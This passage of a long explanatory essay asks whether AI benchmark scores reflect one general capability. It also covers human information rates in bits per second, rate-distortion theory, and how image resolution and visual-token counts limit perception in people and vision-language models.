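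Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found much the same among newer models, using a snapshot of a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main sample has 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. All 96 had scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, as much as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks contribute together. The second component accounted for less than a single benchmark contributes.

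Zhu also hid each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance, and there was a similar gain for the other eight benchmarks. With prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average did better than the factors. A single index therefore captures most of the differences among these models, but probably not all of them.

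Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes such an index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives each model *m* a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap, the formula can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

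The formula assumes a single capability, and the better it predicts the scores, the stronger the evidence for that assumption. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues write that the assumption is "of course not the case" and show where it fails. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI now also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its field.

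The same pattern appears in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounted for about half the variance, less than in the other studies, perhaps because the tests were more varied and the analyst had to estimate many missing scores. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that ranked high on it were good at multi-step tasks with software but weak on video, other visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranking models were all Claude models, and a colleague who was shown the list of benchmarks also identified the pattern as Claude.

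Epoch AI suggests two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI's analyst sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

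Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found more factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they named after the tasks with the highest loadings. The factors include long-document comprehension, precision, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Surprisingly, two question-answering tests ended up on different factors, while arithmetic shared one with a test of faithful summaries, perhaps because both require exactness. Two models with almost identical ratings from human users (1322 and 1316) had quite different profiles across the factors.

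The number of factors, eight, depends a good deal on the method. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's looser rule, aimed for factors that together accounted for 85% of the variance, and required the factors to be uncorrelated. If abilities are correlated, that requirement spreads their shared variation across several factors, which may hide a general factor. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Their finer skills could coexist with a general factor, as the broad abilities do in Carroll's hierarchy.

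### Model size, release date and the choice of tests

A dominant factor may also reflect the mixture of models in the sample. If children aged 4 to 14 took tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed, the older children would do better at all three, and a factor analysis would find a large general factor that consisted mostly of age. The differences in arithmetic and running speed would be real, but they need not come from a single ability.

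Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median is nearly as high between benchmarks in different fields (0.68) as within one field (0.79). It warns that differences in release date can raise these correlations, because some benchmarks cover models released between 2019 and 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In Zhu's sample, release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the trend over time reduces the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample is so small that the true reduction could be zero.

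Kearns (2025) makes a similar criticism in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluding that researchers who report a general ability in language models have largely rediscovered size. A measure has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. The models' sizes ranged from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size alone accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

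Size clearly matters, but Kearns's results don't support the whole conclusion. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the agreement remained. Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences the abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve. Two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, replaced the single dominant one. A comparison model with the curve but without size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the split came from the curve, and adding size made little difference. A similar transformation doesn't always have that effect. In Zhu's data, it raised the first factor's share to 92%.

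The factor also depends on who takes the tests. Most people find the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank the two groups correctly on both tests. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, analyzes people and models together. Its four axes, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, multi-step work and older question-answering tests, predicted left-out scores far better than one axis did. However, only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and the analysts had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

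The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of test-takers. Zhu left the leaderboard's only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it. This was statistically reasonable, but it means the study's general factor is based on text-based tests, which provide little information about vision. Haznitrama and colleagues tried to fill gaps of this kind with NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from clinical psychology. The test-taker works out the missing piece of an abstract pattern (Raven's matrices), searches for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes unnecessarily, and sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

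Ten models from 2025 took the tests, and their average results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which supports a general factor. But the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with the standard benchmarks at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result shows only that the standard benchmarks can't be assumed to cover this ability.

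On all three tests, the models did worse with pictures than with text. In the search game, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also got a text description. The text contained nothing that the picture didn't show, and a picture of a grid normally takes far more bits than a list of box numbers. GPT-5 therefore had trouble extracting the information from the pictures, and receiving them faster wouldn't obviously have helped. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, scoring about 81% on the pictures and 44% on a text version, though these were different people and different puzzles.

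### Differences between systems and changes within one

The general factor, whatever its cause, describes differences between systems, whereas the bandwidth question concerns what happens to a single system when its channel becomes slower or faster. In a hypothetical example, three models differ only in the computing power used to train them. They take four tests, two of them with images.

| | Algebra | Coding | Chart reading | Object counting |
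|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| Medium model | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Large model | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Large model, half the image resolution | 80 | 75 | 50 | 45 |

In the first three rows, more training raises every score. Every pair of tests correlates perfectly, and one factor accounts for 100% of the variance, more than in any real study. Halving the resolution of the images lowers each model's score by 20 points on both visual tests and doesn't change its other two scores, as the last row shows for the large model. If all three models take the tests again at the lower resolution, the factor analysis gives the same result, because subtracting the same number from a whole column doesn't change its correlations.

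In symbols, and leaving out luck, the score of system *i* on test *j* is

$$y_{ij} = b_j + \lambda_j g_i + h_j(R)$$

where $b_j$ is a baseline for the test, *R* is the input rate and $h_j(R)$ is the effect of that rate on the test. When every system in the sample has the same input rate, $h_j(R)$ is a constant, and it vanishes when the analyst rescales the columns. Factor analysis estimates the loadings $\lambda_j$. A bandwidth threshold depends on $h_j$, about which the loadings say nothing.

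A single score would hide the damage in this example. With poor images, the large model's average falls from 72.5 to 62.5. A model that averaged 62.5 at full resolution would get 70 in algebra and 60 in chart reading, but the large model with poor images gets 80 and 50. Real samples are harder to analyze, because newer models often accept longer texts and more detailed images and have also had more training. If input rates rise along with everything else, their effects become part of the general factor, and an analyst can't separate them from the effects of training.

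Finding several factors wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a slow connection makes a model run out of time on every test. All its scores could fall together, even if four separate factors describe how models normally differ.

Van der Maas and colleagues argue that, in psychology generally, what explains differences between people may not explain how any one person's mind works. Hours of practice may explain why some people play chess better than others, but not how anyone chooses a move. Similarly, brain damage can impair specific abilities in one person even when scores across the population show a strong general factor. To find out what the input rate does, an experiment has to vary the rate while keeping the system the same and measure each component separately, as perception experiments do when they vary image detail.

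The effect of a narrow channel also depends on whether the system learned through it or only used it during the test. An adult who takes off their glasses for an afternoon will do worse on visual tests and about as well as usual on a spoken vocabulary test. Poor eyesight throughout childhood could have wider effects. Suppose it lowers the limit on visual ability by 10 points in the two-ability mutualism example. Visual ability then ends up 10.4 points lower, and the other ability ends up 2.1 points lower because it had less help from visual ability as it grew. If the two didn't interact, the other ability would be unaffected. A language model trained on blurred images might likewise differ from one given them only in the test, but we couldn't tell by how much from the size of its general factor.

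## How many bits per second human behaviour uses

People are a good test of the bandwidth proposal because psychologists have been measuring human information rates since the early 1950s. Zheng and Meister (2024) review the results in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion bits per second. If so, Mohanty's formula, which takes the smaller of the sensing and acting capacities, may leave out the capacity that matters most in people.

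### Separating signal from noise

The number of bits in a person's movements depends on how finely an observer measures them. An observer who tracks a scratching hand to the nearest micron can distinguish far more movements, and so counts more bits, than one who tracks it to the nearest centimetre. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by giving the person a task, such as typing, and counting only the differences that change the result.

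In symbols, the information in one second of behaviour is

$$I = H(A) - H(A|C)$$

Here *A* is what the person does in that second, and *H*(*A*) is its entropy, the observer's uncertainty about it in bits. *C* is the context, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context, and it counts as noise. If a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, an observer who can see the manuscript knows every letter in advance, so the noise is zero. All the uncertainty of an observer who can't see the manuscript then counts as signal.

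An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The rate is therefore

$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people also type well below the expert's rate. According to The New York Times (2024), the 168,000 volunteers in the study that supplied the typing speeds averaged 51 words a minute, or about four bits per second.

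Slow fingers might explain these numbers, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perception from movement. They found one in blindfolded speedcubing, where the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, or roughly $2^{65}$, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. In a record solve in 2023, Tommy Cherry studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds:

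$$\frac{65 \text{ bits}}{5.5 \text{ seconds}} \approx 11.8 \text{ bits per second}$$

Cherry then solved it in about 7.3 seconds, a rate of 8.9 bits per second for the same 65 bits. If hands were much slower than perception, solving it should have taken far longer than inspecting it.

In the inspection phase, the competitor has to memorise the cube as well as perceive it. To check whether having to remember lowers the rate, Zheng and Meister looked at a contest with a longer wait. In Speed Cards, competitors memorise the order of a shuffled pack, which contains 226 bits, and can't begin to reproduce it until five minutes after they first see it. The 2018 record holder needed 12.74 seconds with the cards, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. Having to remember for minutes instead of seconds therefore doesn't seem to lower the rate, though memorising the cards still might.

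### One constant or several

Zheng and Meister's other estimates come from laboratory experiments, games and everyday language.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the forearm rapidly between targets | 10–12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
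| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest figure is about ten times the lowest. That range hardly matters to Zheng and Meister, who want to explain why the senses are 100 million times faster than behaviour, but it is wide enough to matter a good deal for a bandwidth threshold. If some level of performance needed 20 bits per second, whether people reached it would depend on which row of the table applied.

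Some of the spread comes from the methods. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech includes much of the redundancy of language. Speech at a comfortable 160 words a minute carries only 13 bits per second if each character counts as one bit. The figure for recognising objects comes from a 1950s experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second and most of them could name two. If each name is a choice among a thousand common nouns, it carries about ten bits, so two names in half a second is 40 bits per second. But the viewers may have kept working after the drawings disappeared, and if they needed a full second, the rate was 20 bits per second.

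Other differences are harder to explain by method. Zheng and Meister count one bit per character for both reading and typing, yet their rate for reading is at least 2.8 times their rate for typing.

The rate can be steady within one kind of task but differ between tasks. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to press a key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps had lit up. Their reaction times grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021) points out that this implies people gained information at a constant rate however hard the choice was. Paul Fitts found a similarly constant rate when people moved their arms between targets of different sizes and distances. The rate was about 5 bits per second for the lamps and 10 to 12 for the arm movements. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision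 Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates that cognitive control, the selection of what to attend to, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. The estimate is based on how accurately people answered when the researchers varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them.

The evidence fits different rates for different tasks better than a single constant, though the rates all lie within a fairly narrow range. It can't show how one person's rates are related, because the record-holders at cards, cubes and typing are different people, each with years of practice at one task.

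### The gap between the senses and behaviour

The figure of a billion bits per second starts from the cones, the cells in the eye that people use for daylight vision. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with noise of about one millivolt, and can change about 20 times a second. The signal is 100 times the noise in voltage and so 10,000 times in power. The Shannon-Hartley formula then gives

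$$20 \times \log_2(10{,}000) \approx 270 \text{ bits per second}$$

One eye has six million cones, which together could carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by 10 bits per second, their estimate for human behaviour. They call the resulting ratio of 100 million the sifting number.

The sifting number compares the most that the cones could carry with what people actually achieve, which makes the gap look larger. In ordinary scenes, neighbouring cones receive much the same light, so they send far less than a billion bits of separate information per second. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which together carry at most 100 million bits per second, assuming 50 electrical pulses a second in each fibre and two bits per pulse. Using that figure would reduce the sifting number to ten million, which still needs explaining. A single neuron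 in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does when typing.

Zheng and Meister describe the brain as working in two modes. The "outer" brain receives signals from millions of receptors and sends signals to millions of muscle fibres, many of them in parallel. The "inner" brain receives the few bits that matter at the moment, combines them with goals and memories, and decides what to do. They understand why the outer brain needs so many neurons, but not why the inner brain does, or why it is so slow.

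Individual neurons are precise, so Zheng and Meister reject the explanation that behaviour is limited because the brain may have to average over thousands of unreliable neurons to get a clear signal. A single optic nerve fibre can signal, to within a millisecond, when the visual feature it responds to appears. Another explanation is that the limit comes from how neurons encode information. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* (2023) models neurons as encoding information in how often they fire, so that more information takes longer to transmit. In simulations, this model reproduces Hick's finding that response time increases roughly linearly with information.

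A large part of the gap arises because the senses work in parallel while deliberate thought does one thing at a time. A guest at a party can follow only one conversation at a time, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second. Psychologists often explain this limit by saying that tasks compete for a limited resource in the brain. Zheng and Meister object that nobody has identified the resource, and that making decisions doesn't seem to need many neurons. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many findings about how monkeys make simple perceptual decisions. A fruit fly flies, navigates, fights and mates with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons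 for 5,000 flies.

Evolution may be part of the answer. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food, and an animal can take only one path at a time. Human thought may have inherited this limit, although that doesn't explain how the brain enforces it. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister suggests investigating whether the brain needs a billion neurons to reroute information quickly, as when a driver glances from the mirror to the speedometer and needs a different 10 bits each time. If it does, that would explain the inner brain's size better than its slowness.

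### What posture and walking add

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister's 10-bit figure omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. He later published a critique with the neuroscientist Andrew Pruszynski.

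Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes reduced the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40. Learning that perfectly means acquiring $\log_2(180/40)$, or about two bits, over their whole upbringing. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that unnoticed images fill the brain with detail, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei, because a person who trips uses the information immediately and need not store it. Staying upright is also a task with an obvious standard of success, so Zheng and Meister's own definition gives no reason to exclude it.

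How much would posture add? Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, offers a rough calculation. It takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each of them ten positions, and samples them ten times a second:

$$14 \times \log_2(10) \times 10 \approx 465 \text{ bits per second}$$

This calculation treats each joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier, but real bodies are more predictable. If a joint can only stay where it is or move one position either way in a tenth of a second, the total falls to about 222 bits per second. If the 14 groups also move together in three coordinated patterns, as legs and arms do in walking, it falls to about 48. Not all of those bits would matter for staying upright. But the calculation also leaves out most of the body's joints and measures the rest coarsely.

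Zheng and Meister report one measurement of a reflex, in flies rather than humans. When the surroundings rotate, a tethered fly twists to follow them. They calculate a rate of 0.62 bits per second from published recordings of the twisting force, about a hundredth of what one neuron in the fly's visual system conveys about the same kind of movement. A fast reflex can evidently have a low information rate. But the recordings cover only one dimension of flight, and a free fly controls several at once.

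*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. A skilled speedcuber may decide only a few times a second which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. Each turn also requires the fingers to grip, push and correct their position, but practised movement routines, the spinal cord and the sense of touch handle most of this. On this account, the figure of 10 bits per second counts the choices but not the bodily control that carries them out. Sauerbrei's objection is then strongest against the broad claim that human behaviour as a whole runs at that rate.

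### Where the tightest limit lies

Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests that the minimum rule is true of people but not very informative. The optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, so the rule implies that the muscles set the limit. But the rate barely changes when speedcubing removes most of the movement from the task. The tightest limit on such tasks therefore seems to be the processing between the senses and the muscles, which the formula leaves out.

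An experiment that changed the brain's processing and left the ears alone would test this more directly. Fang Fang (2026) describes one from Peking University in a Chinese newspaper article, *开辟脑机接口“通信带宽”增强新范式*. The team studied the alpha rhythm, a regular oscillation in the brain's electrical activity, and found that people with a faster rhythm could understand faster speech. They then applied a weak alternating current through the scalp to speed up or slow down the rhythm. Only speeding it up helped people recognise speech that had been too fast for them. Recordings from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients linked the speed limit to the rhythm in the auditory cortex, but not to the rhythms in the areas for vision and touch. This is good evidence for an internal limit on understanding speech. It also suggests that the limit is specific to hearing, which again supports several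 limits rather than one.

Output speed still matters in some cases. If people can read silently at 28 bits per second or more but type at 10, slow fingers may account for some of the difference, although choosing what to type and checking it also take time. Output speed matters most clearly for people with paralysis. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes intended speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. Both are slower than an expert typist, so a better implant could help these users considerably. Elon Musk hopes that implants from his company Neuralink will also let healthy people communicate much faster with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still communicate at only about 10 bits per second and could just as well use a telephone. *More Electrodes,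 Faster Minds?* leaves open whether the brain also contains a faster stream of plans or meanings, because the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies.

Sauerbrei's objection strengthens one part of the case for an internal limit. If the body's muscles together express hundreds of bits per second while a person walks, motor capacity in general can't be keeping deliberate behaviour near 10 bits per second, although the fingers could still be slow. But the objection also means that the internal limit doesn't apply to everything a person does. The signals that correct a stumble largely bypass deliberate thought, and their limits may lie in the senses, the nerves or the muscles. A single minimum for the whole person would be misleading, because different activities use different routes through the nervous system. Someone who dictates a letter while walking uses two at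 once. Numb feet would impair the walking but barely affect the dictation, and sharper hearing would probably improve neither.

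## How perception improves with input rate

Perception is the component for which the effect of the input rate is easiest to calculate. Rate-distortion theory, which also began with Shannon, gives the smallest error that any system can achieve at each information rate. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, turn this round and ask for the fewest bits that keep the average error within a limit δ:

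$$R_{\min}(\delta) = \min\{\, I(X;Z) : \text{average error} \le \delta \,\}$$

Here *X* is the signal, such as an image, and *Z* is the description of it that the system keeps. The task sets the limit δ. The minimum is over every possible way of describing the signal, including any that nobody has invented yet. The rate-distortion curve plots the smallest error against the rate.

### A curve with no threshold of its own

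The standard example is a signal whose values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian signal), with the error measured as the average squared difference. The smallest error is then

$$D(R) = \sigma^2 \cdot 2^{-2R}$$

where σ² is the signal's variance and *R* is the number of bits per sample. With no information, the best guess is always the average, and the error equals the variance. One bit per sample cuts the error to 25% of the variance, a second bit to 6.25% and a third to 1.6%.

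Suppose that temperature readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of eight degrees. The typical error (the square root of *D*) is eight degrees with no information, four with one bit per reading, two with two bits and one with three. The first bit removes four degrees of error and the third only one. Further bits keep reducing the error by smaller amounts, and the curve has no bend that would mark a natural threshold. Real systems do somewhat worse than the curve. If the one bit only indicates whether each reading is above or below average, 36% of the variance remains, compared with 25% on the curve. Getting closer to 25% requires coding many readings together.

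A threshold appears when a task demands a fixed accuracy. Rearranging the formula gives the rate that the task needs:

$$R \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

Someone deciding whether to wear a coat may accept a typical error of four degrees, which takes one bit per reading. A laboratory that needs a typical error of a quarter of a degree must have five bits per reading. With fewer, no amount of intelligence can reach that precision from these readings alone, though four bits would be more than enough for deciding about the coat. The input rate needed depends on the task, which is also why billjackson7's sampling rates for Morse code and speech differed.

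The shape of the curve also depends on how one measures error. For a question with a fixed list of answers, Dubois and colleagues use the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. The curve is then a straight line, because each bit removes one bit of error until none is left. Once ten bits have identified which of a thousand common objects a picture shows, further bits about the picture don't help answer that question.

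Whether a more complicated world requires a higher rate depends on which mistakes matter, as Marzen and DeDeo (2015) show in *The evolution of lossy compression*. An animal may die if it mistakes a tiger for a bush, but it can safely mistake a tiger for a lion. In their model, each possible confusion has a random penalty, and the animal keeps its average penalty below some limit. If that limit is above the penalty for the most harmless confusion, the required rate levels off as the number of possible situations grows, because there are more harmless confusions too. With one common distribution of penalties, 6.6 bits are enough to keep the average penalty to 1% of that from random guessing, however many situations there are.

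An animal that tolerates less error needs more bits as the number of situations grows. To keep the average harm per perception to half that of the least harmful confusion, it needs at least five bits for a thousand situations and ten for a million. Real harms aren't random, but Marzen and DeDeo find the same pattern when the harms are partly correlated.

### Naming an image and reconstructing it

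Dubois and colleagues compared how many bits are needed to identify a handwritten digit and to reconstruct its image. Identifying the digit needs, in theory, only the 3.3 bits that any decimal digit holds. Their compressor used 5.7 bits when it learned from examples grouped by digit. A conventional neural compressor, which tries to reconstruct the image, used 130 bits per digit.

They then tried photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. They compressed the internal description of each photograph produced by CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. An average photograph took 1.49 million bits as a JPEG file, while its compressed description took about 1,350. A small classifier that received only the compressed descriptions named 76.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for a strong classifier of the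 time that worked from the original images.

Dubois and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to trace the outlines of objects from such a description, and nobody can recover the discarded detail if the task changes later.

The figure also doesn't apply directly to a sensor, because CLIP processed the whole photograph before the compressor discarded anything. The number of bits a task needs depends on whether the data is cut down before or after it is processed. A camera that could send only 1,350 bits would send 56 ordinary pixels of 24 bits each. A drone can report what it has found over a very slow radio link if it has a good camera and a good computer on board, but with a 56-pixel camera it mostly can't, even if its radio is excellent.

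### What people recognise in tiny images

People recognise scenes surprisingly well from low-resolution images. *How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009) found that people could identify the type of scene from colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 24,576 bits before compression. They could also name four or five objects in each scene with 80% accuracy, although some of those objects were unrecognisable on their own. A blog post about the same experiments, xcorr's *how many pixels make an object like 30* (2011), adds that people reached 75% on outdoor scenes at 16 × 16 pixels and often beat chance at 4 × 4.

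Searston, Thompson and colleagues (2019) tested even lower resolutions in *How low can you go?* and found that people could tell categories of image apart well above chance at 2 × 2 pixels. Beating chance takes little information, though, because the average colour alone is often enough to tell a beach from a forest.

The objects that people could name only in context show how knowledge can replace input. A grey smudge is hard to identify on its own, but if it's on a desk behind a keyboard, it is probably a monitor. The viewer already knows a lot about offices, so the image has to supply only the few bits that distinguish this office from others.

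Recognising an object takes a higher resolution when the background is cluttered. *Motion Parallax Improves Object Recognition in the Presence of Clutter* reports a test with 70 online participants, meant to help design artificial vision for blind people. The median recognition rate was 100% at 480 × 480 pixels and 50% at 20 × 20. Adding a little background clutter to the small images lowered the rate to 30%, and adding more lowered it to 10%. All three small versions had the same number of pixels, so a resolution that is adequate for an object on a plain background can be far too low for the same object on a crowded shelf.

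More time doesn't fully make up for missing detail. In *Recognition of a Virtual Scene via Simulated Prosthetic Vision*, people identified furniture and a plant in a virtual room at three resolutions. At the lowest resolution, they took an average of 92 seconds and were right 51% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 86% at the middle resolution and 97% at the highest, even though their average time fell to 43 seconds and then 19.

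### Resolution and visual tokens in AI models

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, first converts each image into visual tokens. These are lists of numbers that its language component processes alongside the words of the question. The number of bits per token varies, so the token count is only a rough measure of input.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, varied the image size while leaving each model unchanged, which is the kind of experiment that the bandwidth question needs. They tested 26 models on four sets of questions about detailed images, at sizes from 224 pixels to 8K. The share of wrong answers roughly followed

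$$L(N,R) = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the size of the language component, *R* is now the number of visual tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The last term shrinks as the tokens increase, but slowly. If β were 0.5, halving that part of the error would take four times as many tokens. In the Gaussian example, half a bit more per sample would do it.

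Adding tokens affects only the last term, so the error of a model of a given size can't fall below the sum of the other two, however detailed the image. Zhao and colleagues also tried a formula in which the scarcer of the two resources largely determines the error, as the minimum rule would suggest for a bottleneck. That formula didn't fit well enough to justify its extra parameter.

Each case is one question put to one series of models. In about 31% of cases, average accuracy across all sizes was below 20%. In these cases, the probability of the right answer rose by only 0.014 between the smallest and largest amounts of computing, compared with 0.239 in the middle group. Some of these cases may reveal little about perception, since random guessing on a question with four options would score 25%, and a lower score suggests a misleading question or a wrong answer key. But the pattern across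 skills is plausible. For reading text and identifying objects, the fitted error usually fell to nearly zero as models and images grew. For reasoning about scenes in aerial photographs, it levelled off at 78%.

The gain from a larger image also depends on how many tokens the model produces from it. The InternVL models produce about the same number whatever the image size, so a larger image barely increases their input, while the QwenVL models produce many more tokens from a larger image. For a fixed computing budget, Zhao and colleagues recommend a larger language component for InternVL and more visual tokens for QwenVL. *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (2024) had recommended the largest possible language component and very few visual tokens, perhaps as few as one, four or 16. The two sets of recommendations may not conflict much. Zhao and colleagues point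 out that earlier work on this trade-off used images only 336 pixels across, which have little fine detail for extra tokens to preserve.

### Reading a page through a few tokens

Text makes a cleaner test because the experimenter knows exactly what the image contains. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) built a model that reads images of pages through a small number of visual tokens. They tested it on 100 English pages, measuring each page's length in text tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the share of the text the model got right, with text tokens per visual token in brackets.

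| Text tokens on the page | 64 visual tokens | 100 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 96.5% (10.5) | 98.5% (6.7) |
| 900–1,000 | 85.9% (15.1) | 96.8% (9.7) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 59.1% (19.7) | 87.1% (12.6) |

The model makes few mistakes up to about ten text tokens per visual token, and accuracy declines beyond that. The bottom row is based on only four pages. On another set of documents, slides needed 64 visual tokens for a fairly good transcript, with errors in about 12% of the characters. Newspapers had errors in 94% of the characters at that setting, and the error rate fell to 12% only in a mode that averages about 800 tokens per page.

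In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced the words with random letters to test how much of this was reading and how much was guessing. Accuracy fell from 88% to 20% with 64 visual tokens, and from 98% to 62% with 256. The model also corrected words that weren't mistakes. When they changed "Speaker" to "Squeaker" in a sentence, the model wrote "Square".

They conclude that most of the accuracy at high compression comes from linguistic guesswork. That seems too harsh, because English carries about one bit per character and random upper- and lower-case letters carry 5.7, so a page of random letters contains more than five times as much information. Any reader limited to a fixed number of bits should do worse on it. Using knowledge of English to save bits is also good practice for ordinary English text, but it is risky for serial numbers, unusual names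 and misprints, where a fluent guess looks just like a correct reading. Some of the drop in accuracy on random text was avoidable, though, since PaddleOCR-v5, a more conventional system that recognises letters separately from interpreting the language, still got 89.5% of it right.

Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, found something more like a threshold. They gave DeepSeek-OCR longer and longer texts, made from shuffled blocks so that it couldn't rely on the story. It transcribed short texts almost perfectly. Its results became erratic as the texts got longer, and beyond a point they call the "hard wall", errors jumped to more than 60% of the text.

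In the erratic range, moving the image by a few pixels usually restored a nearly perfect transcript. The model divides an image into small squares, and a bad alignment splits letters between them. Beyond the wall, moving the image didn't help. To check whether the letters had simply become too small, Zhuang and colleagues pasted short and long texts onto canvases of the same size, so that the letters shrank equally. The model still transcribed the short texts more accurately, and they conclude that the long ones had exceeded the tokens' capacity. This is reasonable evidence, but a longer text also requires a longer answer, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

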